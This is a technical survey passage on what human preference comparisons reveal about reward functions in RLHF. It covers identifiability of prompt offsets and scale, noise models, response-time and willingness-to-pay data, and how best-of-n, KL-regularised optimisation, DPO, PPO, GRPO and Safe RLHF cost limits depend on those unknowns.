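*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) proves that no algorithm given only ordinal labels can always select the most preferred language model from a set of feasible ones. In the paper's example, one model fixes a critical medical error on one prompt, an improvement worth 100, while another polishes the style on two prompts, worth 0.2 each. The second model wins two of the three labels. The theorem treats each label as a noiseless report of a preference, so it does not apply to unlimited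 noisy labels with a known link function. Whitfill and Slocum reply that one label per pair is too few to estimate a choice rate, but this objection concerns estimation rather than identifiability.

### Is the order enough?

Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model does not need to capture the size of the gaps between rewards, because best-of-n sampling picks the same response under any strictly increasing function of the true reward. They therefore propose training for *order consistency*, the rate at which the model's ranking of two responses agrees with the labels. Their argument assumes only that labellers rank two responses correctly more often when the true gap between them is wider. Logistic and normal noise both satisfy this assumption.

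This view allows a simpler training method. An ordinary classifier predicts from a single response whether labellers chose it, and its log-odds serve as the reward. Sun and colleagues compared such classifiers with Bradley–Terry models in more than 12,000 training runs, using six language models and two datasets, and concluded that the classifiers are an effective alternative.

The classifier's gaps differ from the true gaps. If labellers compare every pair within prompts A and B equally often, A1 wins 80.6% of its comparisons and A2 wins 50%, so their log-odds differ by 1.42. B1 wins 73.1% and B2 wins 26.9%, a difference of 2. The true gap is 1 in both cases. The classifier ranks the responses to each prompt correctly, but the sizes of its gaps depend on which other responses each one was compared with.

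Whether the relative sizes of reward gaps matter depends on how the reward is used. KL-regularised optimisation makes a response's probability proportional to its reference probability times e^(r/β), so stretching some gaps relative to others changes the policy. Order consistency also requires the right order between responses to different prompts, which the usual comparisons within a single prompt do not determine.

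### When the noise varies between comparisons

So far we have assumed that the noise is the same for every pair. Whitfill and Slocum give an example where this is implausible. Nearly everyone will prefer a response without an obvious spelling mistake to the same response with one, and nearly everyone will prefer accurate health information to dangerous advice. Because the choice rates are similar, Bradley–Terry assigns both pairs a similar reward gap. But the spelling mistake matters far less, and people choose consistently in that pair because they reliably notice it.

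One remedy is to let the model learn how noisy each response is. In the Gaussian model that *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* studies, the utility of a response varies around a mean r with standard deviation s, and

P(y preferred to y′) = Φ((r − r′) / √(s² + s′²)).

Multiplying all means and standard deviations by the same positive number, or adding a constant to all means, leaves every choice rate unchanged. The paper proves this for one factor and one constant applied to the whole dataset. Because labellers compare responses only within a prompt, the factor and the constant can both differ from prompt to prompt. The reward then loses the common unit that fixed noise gave it, so a gap of 1 on prompt A need not equal a gap of 1 on prompt B.

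Comparisons often leave more than a shift and a joint scale undetermined. A prompt with m responses has m means and m standard deviations, so 2m − 2 unknowns remain after one fixes the zero and the unit. The comparisons supply m(m − 1)/2 choice rates. Two responses give one rate for two unknowns, and three responses give three rates for four unknowns. At least four responses are needed for the shift and joint scale to be all that is undetermined. The order of any two compared responses can be identified in every case, because the one with the higher mean is always chosen more than half the time.

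Labels about single responses can supply the missing scale. Suppose labellers judge whether a response clears a low bar at 0 and a high bar at 1, and its utility exceeds them in 84.1% and 69.1% of judgements, respectively. Under the Gaussian model, the mean utility r is then one standard deviation s above the low bar and half a standard deviation above the high bar. The bars are 1 apart, so half a standard deviation equals 1, which gives s = 2 and r = 2. With the low bar alone, r = 1 and s = 1 would fit just as well.

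The two bars fix the unit and the zero for every prompt if labellers apply the same bars to all prompts, whether the response is a recipe or a piece of code. In the experiments, the anchor labels came from cutting the scores of an external reward model or a language-model judge at two quantiles. If the external reward model was trained on comparisons within prompts, its prompt offsets are arbitrary and carry over to the anchors. The proof also requires judgements of the same response to vary, because it uses the share that clear each bar, but a fixed score gives a response the same two labels every time. The method still improved on the baselines across four datasets, and it recovered both means and variances in a simulation.

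A harder problem arises when the noise depends on the particular pair. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* describes the log-odds of a choice as

η + β · Δ,

where Δ is the reward difference that a labeller would see after careful thought, β ≥ 0 measures how much attention the comparison receives, and η is a default, such as a habit of choosing the first response shown. If 52.5% of labellers prefer one response, the log-odds are 0.1. With full attention (β = 1) and no default, the responses are almost equally good. With β = 0.02, the gap is 5 and most people missed it. An answer that is fluent but subtly wrong could easily produce such a near-tie.

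Labels alone cannot separate the three terms, because for any reward and attention levels, some set of defaults will reproduce the choice rates exactly. If 73.1% prefer A1 to A2, A2 might still be better by 1, with a default of 2 in favour of A1's more confident format. Even without defaults, any reward that agrees with the majority on every compared pair will fit, given suitable attention levels. Low attention also makes each label less informative. When gaps are small, the number of labels needed to find out which response is better is proportional to 1/β², so a tenth of the attention requires about a hundred times as many labels.

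Uneven attention can even reverse the order that a Bradley–Terry model learns. Let A1, A2 and A3 have careful rewards of 2, 1 and 0, and suppose that the difference between A2 and A3 is especially easy to see:

| Comparison | Careful reward difference | Attention β | Share choosing the better response |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 over A2 | 1 | 0.4 | 59.9% |
| A1 over A3 | 2 | 0.2 | 59.9% |
| A2 over A3 | 1 | 2 | 88.1% |

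The majority of labellers prefers the better response in every pair, yet the fitted reward wrongly ranks A2 first, above A1. When labellers compare all pairs equally often, Bradley–Terry ranks responses by their average win rate, which is 64.1% for A2 and 59.9% for A1, so collecting more labels would not correct the ranking. The error can be detected only because labellers compared all three pairs, which shows that the log-odds around this triangle do not sum to zero.

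### Other data on the strength of preference

People can give evidence about how strong their preferences are in ways other than choosing between two responses. Researchers have proposed several kinds of such evidence, which differ in what they can identify and in the assumptions about people that they require.

| Data | What it identifies | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Choices with decision times | Utility gap and labeller's caution, in units of the noise in the evidence | Evidence accumulates at a rate equal to the gap |
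| Order of one labeller's response times | Order of the gaps | Faster means stronger for that labeller |
| Agreement rates | Choice rates | Same link for all pairs |
| Choices between lotteries | Order of the gaps | People maximise expected utility |
| Graded preferences | Coarse order of the gaps | Everyone uses the grades in the same way |
| Comparisons of two preferences | Order of the gaps | People can judge which preference is stronger |
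| Willingness to pay | Gaps in units of money | Utility rises linearly with money |

Wherever a row gives the order of the gaps, rich alternatives again fix the reward up to shift and scale.

**Response times.** People tend to decide quickly when one option is much better. The drift-diffusion model, a standard account of decisions in psychology, explains why. Evidence builds up noisily, drifting at a rate v equal to the utility difference, until it reaches a threshold a in favour of one option or −a in favour of the other. The probability of choosing the first option is σ(2av). As *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) points out, this is just Bradley–Terry if one ignores the times. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) interprets the threshold as caution: a cautious person waits for more evidence and so chooses more slowly and more consistently.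 The mean decision time is (a / v) · tanh(av), which separates cases that choices alone confuse:

| Utility difference v | Caution a | Choice rate | Mean decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.731 | 0.23 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.731 | 0.92 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 0.731 | 3.70 |

The reward's unit still comes from noise, in this case the noise in the evidence. The recorded time also includes time spent on things other than deciding, especially reading, and long responses take longer to read regardless of their quality. *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (2025) extends estimation beyond the drift-diffusion model and notes that response times can often be recovered from time stamps, even in experiments that weren't designed to use them. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) applies the drift-diffusion model to labellers who each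 have their own utilities.

*Attention Limited Reward Learning* reports an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 judgements about which of two bars was closer to a target angle. The gap, meaning how much closer one bar was than the other, was known for each pair. A single choice carried 0.33 bits of information about which bar was closer but only 0.0001 bits about the size of the gap. The response time carried 0.035 bits about the size of the gap, and the average time fell from 2.2 seconds for ties to 1.4 seconds for the widest gaps. People's sensitivity to the same gap varied by a factor of six, which is direct evidence that noise differs between labellers.

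The paper recommends using response times to distinguish a near-tie from a large difference that labellers overlook. This would work if labellers overlook the difference because they are hurrying, since hurried choices are fast as well as inconsistent. It would fail if inattention slows the build-up of evidence, because the rate of build-up (the drift) would then be β · Δ, and both choices and response times would depend only on that product.

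*ResponseRank* does not rely on any such model. It sorts comparisons by response time within a group, such as those from one labeller, and trains the reward model to assign larger reward gaps to faster choices. It uses only the order of the times within each group, so labellers can differ in speed. On synthetic data with simulated response times, the method matched Bradley–Terry's performance with 61% to 83% as much data. Shuffling the times removed the advantage, which confirms that it came from the times.

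*ResponseRank* can also use agreement between labellers as its signal of preference strength. Unlike response time, the share of labellers who prefer one response is an estimate of the choice rate, so it would add no information if labels were unlimited. It is useful because real datasets are finite and often contain only one label in place of several votes, which loses the agreement rate.

**Lotteries.** Choices between gambles can reveal the order of utility gaps even when the choices contain no noise. An expected-utility maximiser prefers a coin flip between w and z to one between x and y if u(w) + u(z) > u(x) + u(y), which rearranges to u(w) − u(x) > u(y) − u(z). For prompt A, someone with utilities 2, 1 and 0 for A1, A2 and A3 is indifferent between A2 for certain and a coin flip between A1 and A3. Someone with utilities 100, 1 and 0 prefers the coin flip.

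The method depends on people treating the gamble as the theory requires. Baccelli and Mongin recount how Davidson, Suppes and Siegel tried it in 1957 with small sums of money. Their subjects seemed to care whether a coin landed heads or tails, so the experimenters switched to a die engraved with the meaningless syllables ZEJ and ZOJ. The results did not settle whether people maximise expected utility. Baccelli and Mongin also caution that the resulting utility is cardinal only relative to the expected-utility formula. If expected utilities are all positive, squaring them leaves the ranking of gambles unchanged, so interpreting differences in utility as strengths of preference takes a further step.

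**Graded preferences.** Asking labellers whether a response is "slightly" or "much" better is easier, but they may use those words differently. In *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025) propose asking which of two preferences is stronger. The two preferences can concern different prompts, so the answers put the gaps between responses in a single order across all prompts. Suppes and Winet started from nearly the same judgement.

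To test the idea, Chittepu and colleagues built such labels from the scores in an existing dataset and used the gap for each weaker preference as a minimum for the gap for the stronger one. One version of the method predicted held-out preferences about 8 percentage points more accurately than the best alternative. It also ordered the gaps well, but their sizes were not proportional to the true ones. This would be expected if the labels convey only the order of the gaps, since the data had one pair per prompt and so no gap was the sum of two others. Another version, which sampled strong preferences more often, was less accurate, but its gap sizes were closer to proportional.

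To measure willingness to pay, Whitfill and Slocum asked five labellers how much they would pay to replace one response with another, for more than 25,000 pairs. The labellers did not actually pay, and the question added roughly 6–10% to the time per pair. If utility rises linearly with money, the answers give reward differences in a unit that is the same for all prompts. In 1955, Suppes and Winet had considered the same question under the weaker assumption that people pay more for a larger gain in utility, which gives only the order of the differences.

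A model trained on these amounts predicted held-out amounts with 56% less squared error than one trained on choices. Some of that advantage may come from a difference in units, since a model trained on choices expresses its gaps in units of noise, and the mismatch increases squared error unless the gaps are first rescaled. Bradley–Terry assumes logistic noise in the judgement of each pair but does not restrict how gaps vary from pair to pair. It therefore does not require the stated amounts to follow a logistic distribution, although Whitfill and Slocum count it against the model that they do not.

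## Which policies and decisions the missing information can change

The unknown prompt offset and the uncertain sizes of the reward differences matter only for uses of the reward that depend on them. One can test for this dependence by adding a prompt offset, multiplying every reward by the same positive number, or applying an increasing function such as cubing, and checking whether each change affects the result.

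### Best-of-n sampling

Applying an increasing function to the reward doesn't change which response best-of-n returns, even if the function differs from prompt to prompt. Suppose A1, A2 and A3 have rewards 2, 1 and 0, a policy gives them equal probability, and a developer draws four samples. Best-of-4 returns A1 if at least one sample is A1, which has probability 1 − (2/3)⁴ = 0.802. It returns A2 with probability 0.185 and A3 with probability 0.012. These probabilities are the same if the rewards are 7, 6 and 5 (an offset of 5) or 8, 1 and 0 (the cubes).

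Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *InfAlign*, give the general formula for a policy with so many possible responses that ties don't matter:

probability that best-of-n returns y = n · π(y | x) · C(x, y)^(n−1).

Here C(x, y) is the *calibrated reward*, the probability that y scores higher than another response drawn from the same policy. It depends only on y's rank among the responses to x. Replacing C with 1 − C gives the worst of n samples, which is what an attacker gets by asking n times and keeping the most harmful answer.

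### The KL-regularised optimum

KL-regularised optimisation uses more of the reward. For one prompt, it chooses the policy π that maximises

Σ_y π(y | x) · [r(x, y) − β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))],

where π_ref is the reference policy. To solve this, define a candidate policy

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x), with Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β).

Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving this equation for r and substituting the result into the objective turns it into

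β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*).

The first term doesn't depend on π, and the divergence is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the unique optimum. Adding C(x) to the reward multiplies both the numerator of π* and Z(x) by e^(C(x)/β), so π* stays the same.

With a uniform reference policy, prompt A gives:

| Rewards of A1, A2, A3 | β | Optimal probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0 | 1 | 0.665, 0.245, 0.090 |
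| 7, 6, 5 (offset) | 1 | 0.665, 0.245, 0.090 |
| 4, 2, 0 (doubled) | 1 | 0.867, 0.117, 0.016 |
| 2, 1, 0 | 0.5 | 0.867, 0.117, 0.016 |
| 8, 1, 0 (cubed) | 1 | 0.9988, 0.0009, 0.0003 |

Doubling the rewards has the same effect as halving β, because the formula depends only on r/β. Developers tune β anyway, so not knowing the unit of the reward does little harm, though a β that works for one reward model may be far too weak or too strong for another. No choice of β can undo the cubing. Under the original rewards, the ratio of A1's probability to A2's equals the ratio of A2's to A3's for every β, but under the cubed rewards the two ratios are very different.

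Dividing π* by the reference policy and taking logarithms inverts the formula and recovers every reward difference within the prompt, provided that the reference policy gives each response nonzero probability. Two rewards therefore lead to the same optimal policy only if they differ by a prompt offset. Skalse and colleagues order data sources and applications by how finely they divide up the possible rewards. Bradley–Terry choices on connected responses and the KL-regularised optimum divide them equally finely, so the data supply exactly the information needed to determine this optimum, which is more than best-of-n requires.

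A developer who distrusts the sizes of the reward gaps can use the calibrated reward in place of r, so that KL-regularised optimisation, like best-of-n, depends only on how the rewards rank the responses. For prompt A with a uniform reference, the calibrated rewards are 0.833, 0.5 and 0.167 (counting a tie as half a win), and the optimal policy for β = 1 gives the three responses probabilities of 0.448, 0.321 and 0.230. The cubed rewards lead to the same policy because cubing preserves the ranking.

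Balashankar and colleagues prove that this policy maximises the win rate against the reference policy minus the KL penalty. A response wins if its reward is higher. They estimated each rank from 100 samples per prompt and bounded the error below 0.136 with 95% probability, so the ranks are fairly rough. By also applying a function suited to best-of-4, they raised the best-of-4 win rate by up to 3% on a helpfulness dataset and 8% on summarisation, compared with the best alternative. They judged wins using a larger reward model, which agrees with human labels only about 77% of the time.

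### Direct preference optimisation

Solving the formula for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log(π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x).

The last term depends only on the prompt, so it is a prompt offset. Dropping it leaves the implicit reward described earlier, which is in the same equivalence class and depends only on the policy. *Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO) puts this implicit reward into the Bradley–Terry loss and trains the policy π to predict the labels. With unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible policy, this gives the same policy as fitting a reward model and then finding its KL-regularised optimum.

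Computing Z(x) would mean summing over every possible response, which is infeasible for a language model. But Z(x) cancels from every comparison within a prompt, so the preference data can't determine it and DPO doesn't need to compute it.

Each equivalence class contains exactly one reward with Z(x) = 1 on every prompt, and DPO represents that one. With a uniform reference and β = 1, its values are 0.691, −0.309 and −1.309 for prompt A, and 0.380 and −0.620 for prompt B. The values are the same whether one starts from the original reward r or from r′, which adds 5 to both of prompt B's rewards. The gaps within each prompt are still 1. DPO's implicit reward also places A1 above B1 by 0.311, but this difference comes from the normalisation, not the labels.

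Normalising fixes one constant per prompt, which is enough only if comparisons connect the responses. In the earlier prompt D example, no comparison joined the two pairs of responses, and three very different rewards fitted the data. With a uniform reference and β = 1, the corresponding policies choose D1 with probabilities 0.51, 0.09 and 0.86. All three have the same DPO loss, so the labels can't determine which policy training reaches.

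### Offsets during training

Reinforcement learning approaches the KL-regularised optimum in steps estimated from sampled responses, and an offset C(x) can make those steps noisier. The basic method, the policy gradient, follows the expected value of r(x, y) · ∇log π(y | x) over responses drawn from π. An offset adds C(x) · Σ_y ∇π(y | x) to this expected value. The added term is zero because the probabilities always sum to one, but the estimate from any single response still includes C(x) · ∇log π(y | x), which is usually not zero.

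Take prompt B and a policy with one parameter θ that chooses B1 with probability σ(θ), starting at θ = 0. The gradient estimate from one sample is then:

| Reward | If the sample is B1 | If the sample is B2 | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r (1.5 and 0.5) | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| r′ (6.5 and 5.5) | 3.25 | −2.75 | 0.25 | 3 |
| Either, minus its mean | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |

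Training on r′ takes 36 times as many samples to estimate the gradient equally well. Subtracting a *baseline*, the policy's mean reward for the prompt, removes this difference. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) show in *Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization* that with this baseline the gradient is an average over pairs of responses in which the reward appears only as r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂), so any offset shared by the two responses cancels.

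Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), long the standard algorithm for this stage, instead subtracts a value that a second network predicts. If training starts from the same value network, r and r′ produce different updates, because the network first has to learn the extra 5. Wu and colleagues prove that PPO lacks the invariance and that DPO has it, as does their own algorithm, which trains on the reward difference between two sampled responses. GPT-4 picked their algorithm's answers over PPO's 57% of the time. But their algorithm also drops the value network and treats each response as a single action instead of a series of tokens, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from the invariance.

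Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) also needs no value network. It samples a group of responses to each prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The subtraction removes the offset and the division removes the scale, separately for each prompt, so r(x, y) and a(x) · r(x, y) + C(x) give identical results for any positive a(x). In a group of two, the responses always receive +1 and −1, whether their rewards differ by 0.01 or by 10. Larger groups keep the relative sizes of the gaps within a prompt, so cubing the rewards changes the result. The rewards 2, 1 and 0 become 1.22, 0 and −1.22, while their cubes, 8, 1 and 0, become 1.40, −0.56 and −0.84.

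If labellers are equally noisy on every prompt, the data identify which prompts have larger reward gaps, and dividing by each prompt's spread discards that information. Less is lost if the noise varies between prompts, because the gaps are then not comparable anyway.

The division also changes the strength of the KL penalty. If groups are large and the penalty stays outside the normalised reward, training settles where π(y | x) is proportional to π_ref(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/(β·s(x))), with s(x) the standard deviation of the policy's own rewards on that prompt. The effective penalty is β · s(x), so it is weakest on prompts whose responses barely differ in reward. Small reward gaps, which are often mostly error in the reward model, can therefore change the policy a lot.

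### Expected reward

The average reward of a policy is a natural number to report, but the data don't determine it. Suppose prompts A and B are equally common. One policy always gives A1 and B1, and another always gives A2 and B2:

| Reward | First policy | Second policy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| r | 1.75 | 0.75 | 1 |
| r′ | 4.25 | 3.25 | 1 |

The data identify the gap between the two averages only if both policies are tested on the same prompts in the same proportions, because the offset then moves both averages by the same amount. If the first policy is tested only on prompt A and the second only on prompt B, the first is ahead by 1.5 under r and behind by 3.5 under r′. A developer tracking a deployed model's average reward could likewise see it change merely because users have started asking different questions.

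The difference in average reward between two policies depends on the sizes of the reward differences, so applying an increasing function to the rewards can change which policy has the higher average. Suppose responses A1, A2 and A3 have rewards of 2, 1 and 0. A policy that always gives A2 has an average reward of 1, while one that gives A1 45% of the time and A3 otherwise has an average of 0.9. If the rewards are cubed, the first policy's average is still 1, but the second's rises to 3.6.

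Some training methods use the absolute value directly. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chi, Chen and Wei, 2025) describes one that adds the value of the best policy to the loss for fitting the reward. This term favours optimistic rewards when new labels can correct them, and pessimistic ones when the dataset is fixed. An offset changes the value by the average of C(x), so shifting every reward by a large enough constant would make the loss arbitrarily low without improving the fit. To prevent this, the method requires the average reward to be zero under a fixed distribution of prompts and responses. Offsets can still differ between prompts, but only their average affects the value, so one condition is enough. In effect, the method measures how much better the best policy is than a fixed alternative, a gap that preference data can identify.

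Selecting training examples across prompts also depends on the offset. *Poolwise* (2026) points out that the share of a reward's variance that lies between prompts can take any value from 0 up to 1 without affecting the pairwise loss. The same problem arises when a developer takes the minimum or median of several reward models with different offsets.

### Limits on expected cost

Absolute levels matter more when a developer sets a limit. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) collect separate judgements of helpfulness and harm. They train a reward model on the first and a *cost model* on the second, then maximise expected reward while keeping expected cost at or below zero. If the cost model learned only from comparisons, adding 5 to every cost would fit the data equally well, but a policy that had met the limit might break it.

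The offset in the cost affects the policy through a weight λ. Training maximises the reward minus λ times the cost, so for a fixed λ the offset cancels like any other. But the algorithm raises λ while the average cost is above the limit and lowers it when the average is below, so an arbitrary zero for the cost makes the trade-off between helpfulness and harm arbitrary.

Dai and colleagues fix the zero with a second kind of label. Crowdworkers marked each response as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories. For each response, the loss then includes

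−log σ(s · c(x, y)),

where c is the cost, and s is +1 for a harmful response and −1 for a safe one. They interpret this as a comparison with an imaginary response on the boundary between safe and harmful, whose cost is zero. In terms of the comparison graph, the imaginary response is joined to the real responses for every prompt, so it connects prompts that were previously separate. If 73.1% of labellers call a response harmful, its cost is 1.

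This works if labellers draw the boundary in the same place for every prompt and are as noisy in labelling single responses as in comparing pairs. When all labellers agree that a response is harmful, fitting the safety labels pushes its cost towards infinity, while a moderate value may fit the comparisons better. One boundary is enough here, unlike in the earlier Gaussian model, because the logistic model fixes the amount of noise.

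The first-round cost model correctly classified 95.6% of test responses as safe or harmful, and the models from the two later rounds did so for about 85%. Over the three rounds, the share of responses that crowdworkers flagged as harmful fell from 53.1% to 2.5%. This measurement doesn't depend on the cost model's zero, because people judged the responses directly.

Dai and colleagues wanted every response to have a cost of at most zero, which requires the correct zero on every prompt. They replaced this with a limit on the average cost because reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee the stricter condition. The average limit depends only on the average offset, but it protects less. Three responses with costs of −3, −3 and 5 average −0.33 and meet the limit, although the third is clearly harmful. Developers can tighten the limit by adjusting a constant in it.

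Some later work keeps the cost limit but trains the cost model on comparisons alone. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) do this and add a statistical test that keeps the probability of returning an unsafe policy below a chosen level. They try it with cost limits of 0, −4, −7, −9 and −12. The guarantee is relative to the learned cost, and comparisons don't determine where that cost's zero lies. For example, a policy with an average cost of −5 passes at a limit of 0, but adding 10 to every cost fits the same comparisons equally well and makes the policy fail. Limiting how much the cost may exceed that of a fixed policy on the same prompts would avoid the problem.

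Their direct comparison with Safe RLHF does not depend on the zero. On 100 test prompts, GPT-4 judged the new method's response less harmful 46% of the time and Safe RLHF's 29% of the time. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) also starts from an expected-cost limit and a cost model trained on harmfulness preferences, but applies the trade-off during text generation, without changing the language model's weights.

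### Non-linear transformations

Developers sometimes transform the reward, for instance so that further improvements to an already good response count for less. If the transformation is non-linear, the offset matters, because it determines where a prompt's responses fall on the curve, and the curve is steeper in some places than in others.

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, derive a transformation that avoids this. They start from a goal: the trained policy should produce the responses that the reference policy would produce if one kept only the good ones. By Bayes' rule, the target is π_ref(y | x) multiplied by the probability that y is good, then normalised. The KL-regularised optimum for β = 1 has this form if the reward is the logarithm of that probability. They call a response good if a labeller would prefer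 it to a chosen reference response, y_ref. Bradley–Terry gives the probability, so the transformed reward is

u(x, y) = log σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y_ref)).

An offset cancels in the subtraction, so the data identify u once someone has chosen the reference response.

Their example compares two responses that beat the reference with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.999. The raw rewards are the log-odds, 4.60 and 6.91. With β = 1, the optimal policy increases the second response's probability relative to the first by a factor of e^2.31, or about 10. After the transformation, the factor is 0.999/0.99, or about 1.01. The smaller factor seems much more sensible, because people would barely notice the difference between two responses this good and a reward model is unlikely to measure it accurately.

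Without the subtraction, the log-sigmoid's results depend on the offset. With a uniform reference policy and β = 1, the resulting policy gives B1 a probability of 0.568 under r and 0.501 under r′. If B2 is the reference response and its reward is subtracted first, the probability is 0.594 under both.

Wang and colleagues tested the two steps separately and together on a helpfulness task. Subtracting the reference reward alone didn't change the results, as expected if an offset doesn't affect the optimum. Applying the log-sigmoid alone made them worse. Using both steps improved on the raw reward at every distance from the original model and reduced shortcuts that the raw reward had encouraged, such as formatting answers as lists or telling users to consult a professional.

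Developers can't determine from preference data which reference response to choose, and the choice affects the policy. For prompt A, with β = 1 and a uniform reference policy, A1 gets a probability of 0.417 if A3 is the reference response and 0.563 if A1 is. The transformed reward is nearly linear well below the reference and flattens above it, so with a higher reference, responses can improve further before the gains in transformed reward shrink. For harmlessness, Wang and colleagues used stock refusals such as "I can't answer that" as the reference. For helpfulness, they used an estimate of the 85th percentile of rewards among the original model's responses to the prompt.

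*A Unified Pairwise Framework for RLHF* (2025) trains a policy to maximise the probability that its response beats a known good answer to the same prompt. That probability also doesn't depend on the offset, but without a logarithm it flattens at both ends, so very poor and very good responses provide little signal for improvement.

### Sums of rewards

Developers often add several rewards together, for example one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. The offsets add up to another function of the prompt, so they don't affect best-of-n or KL-regularised optimisation, but the relative scales of the rewards can change which response has the higher sum. Suppose one response scores 2 for helpfulness and 0 for harmlessness, and another scores 0 and 1.5. The first has the higher sum. If the harmlessness reward is doubled, the second wins by 3 to 2, although the ranking under each reward is unchanged.

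Because noise sets the unit of each reward, adding the rewards with equal weights trades one unit of noise in judgements of helpfulness for one unit in judgements of harm. The exchange rate then depends on how consistently people judge each quality, which is not the same as how much they care about it. Separate comparisons for each quality can't supply the right weights. To find those, people would have to compare pairs in which one response is more helpful but also more harmful.

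Dai and colleagues tried seven fixed weights on the cost, from 0.01 to 100. Weights of 0.5 or less and of 5 or more improved one quality at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 worked better, but not as well as adjusting the weight during training to meet the cost limit.

Wang and colleagues propose adding the transformed rewards instead. If judgements of the different qualities are independent for a given response, the sum of these log-probabilities is the logarithm of the probability that the response is good on every quality. In their example, one response beats its reference with probability 0.9 on both qualities, while another does so with probabilities of 0.45 and 0.99. The raw rewards have the same sum, so the optimal policy favours neither response. The transformed rewards favour the balanced response by a factor of 0.81/0.446, or about 1.8. This method needs no explicit weights,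 but the choice of reference responses has a similar effect. With a lower reference for one quality, the transformed reward for that quality flattens sooner, and more of the training goes towards improving the other.

### What each use ignores

In the table, "same" means that the result does not change. The table assumes that people compare whole responses and that the comparisons link all responses to the same prompt with each other, directly or indirectly. In multi-step tasks, preferences leave more than an offset undetermined.

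| Use of the reward | Add a prompt offset | Multiply all rewards by one positive number | Apply an increasing function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | Same | Same | Same |
| KL-regularised optimum with the calibrated reward | Same | Same | Same |
| KL-regularised optimum with the raw reward | Same | Changes, as if β had changed | Changes |
| GRPO's normalised rewards | Same | Same | Change in groups of three or more |
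| Gap in expected reward between two policies on the same prompts | Same | Size changes, sign does not | Size and sign can change |
| Expected reward of one policy | Changes | Changes | Changes |
| Whether a policy meets a limit on expected cost | Can change | Same if the limit is zero | Can change |
| Log-sigmoid of the raw reward | Changes | Changes | Changes |
| Log-sigmoid after subtracting a reference response's reward | Same | Changes | Changes |
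| Best-of-n on a sum of rewards | Same | Same, but can change if only one reward is multiplied | Can change |
| Top responses pooled across prompts | Can change | Same | Same if the function is the same for all prompts |

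## The prompt offset in trained reward models

The Bradley–Terry loss does not depend on the prompt offset C(x), but a trained network outputs a specific number for every response, so every reward model has some offset. The offset does not affect best-of-n sampling or policy optimisation, but it matters when someone compares scores between prompts, for example to pick the best examples from a large dataset, or combines several reward models.

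Nobody can observe C(x) directly, because it is a difference from an unknown true reward. Researchers instead measure the average score a reward model gives to a prompt's responses. Preference labels don't determine this average, but it follows regular patterns and can contain useful information.

### What sets the offset

The calculation is easiest when training changes only the last layer, so that the reward is w · h(x, y), where h is the network's representation of the response. Razin and colleagues' formula implies that each labelled pair moves the weights w along the difference between its two representations. After training without a penalty on large weights, the average score on a prompt x is

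w₀ · h̄(x) + Σ_i a_i · h̄(x) · (h(x_i, y_w) − h(x_i, y_l)),

where h̄(x) is the average representation of the responses to x, w₀ the starting weights, and a_i ≥ 0 the total size of the training steps on pair i.

The term with w₀ comes from the last layer's starting weights, which developers usually choose at random, so it varies with the random seed. The sum comes from the labels, including those on other prompts. It also depends on how the network represents the responses, which is largely a result of pretraining. Developers normally train all the layers, so the formula is only a guide to practice.

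Shared weights can create an offset through refusals. Suppose labellers rate an answer 2 higher than a refusal whenever they see both. The network may learn to subtract 2 from anything that looks like a refusal. If a prompt's responses are all refusals, its average score will then be 2 lower than that of a similar prompt whose responses are all answers, although no labeller compared the two prompts.

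### Predicting a prompt's average score

Hasanaliyev, Alberti and colleagues (2026), in *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing*, tested how regular these averages are. They took 4,000 prompts, 1,000 each from general chat, instruction following, mathematics and coding. For each prompt, they drew 32 responses from each of five language models and averaged the scores that a reward model gave them. They fitted a linear model on half of the prompts to predict this average. Its only input is an embedding of the prompt, a list of 1,024 numbers that a separate network computes from the prompt's text.

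For the reward model OpenAssistant-RM, the predictions had an R² of 0.46 to 0.59 on the other half of the prompts, depending on the language model. Some of this reflects differences between the four categories, but R² within a category was still between 0.19 and 0.50. Two other reward models, also trained with the Bradley–Terry loss, had predictable averages too, though for one of them R² was low in mathematics with four of the five language models.

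Hasanaliyev and colleagues point out that Bradley–Terry data do not identify a prompt's average reward, so it need not have been predictable at all. But a predictable offset can still be meaningless, because adding a large linear function of the prompt embedding to the reward would push R² close to 1 without changing any choice probability. Their application, which sends each prompt to the language model with the highest predicted reward, doesn't test the offset either, because all the models answer the same prompt and the offset cancels.

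They suggest two explanations for the regularity and call both speculation. Preference datasets contain many prompts but few responses to each, so a fine-tuned language model may generalise most easily by using a single scale for all prompts. Alternatively, some responses, such as refusals, may get low rewards whatever the prompt, which would give different prompts a common structure.

*Poolwise*, a study of how well reward models select data across prompts, replaced every prompt with one fixed instruction, such as "Please respond.", and scored the responses again. Scores still clustered strongly by original prompt, so part of the pattern comes from what the responses to a prompt have in common. The study also trained a probe on the internal state of a pretrained model that had not been trained on preferences. The probe predicted 11% to 40% of the variance in average scores on new prompts.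 This fits the idea that pretraining shapes the offset, but a probe can't show that the reward model uses the same information.

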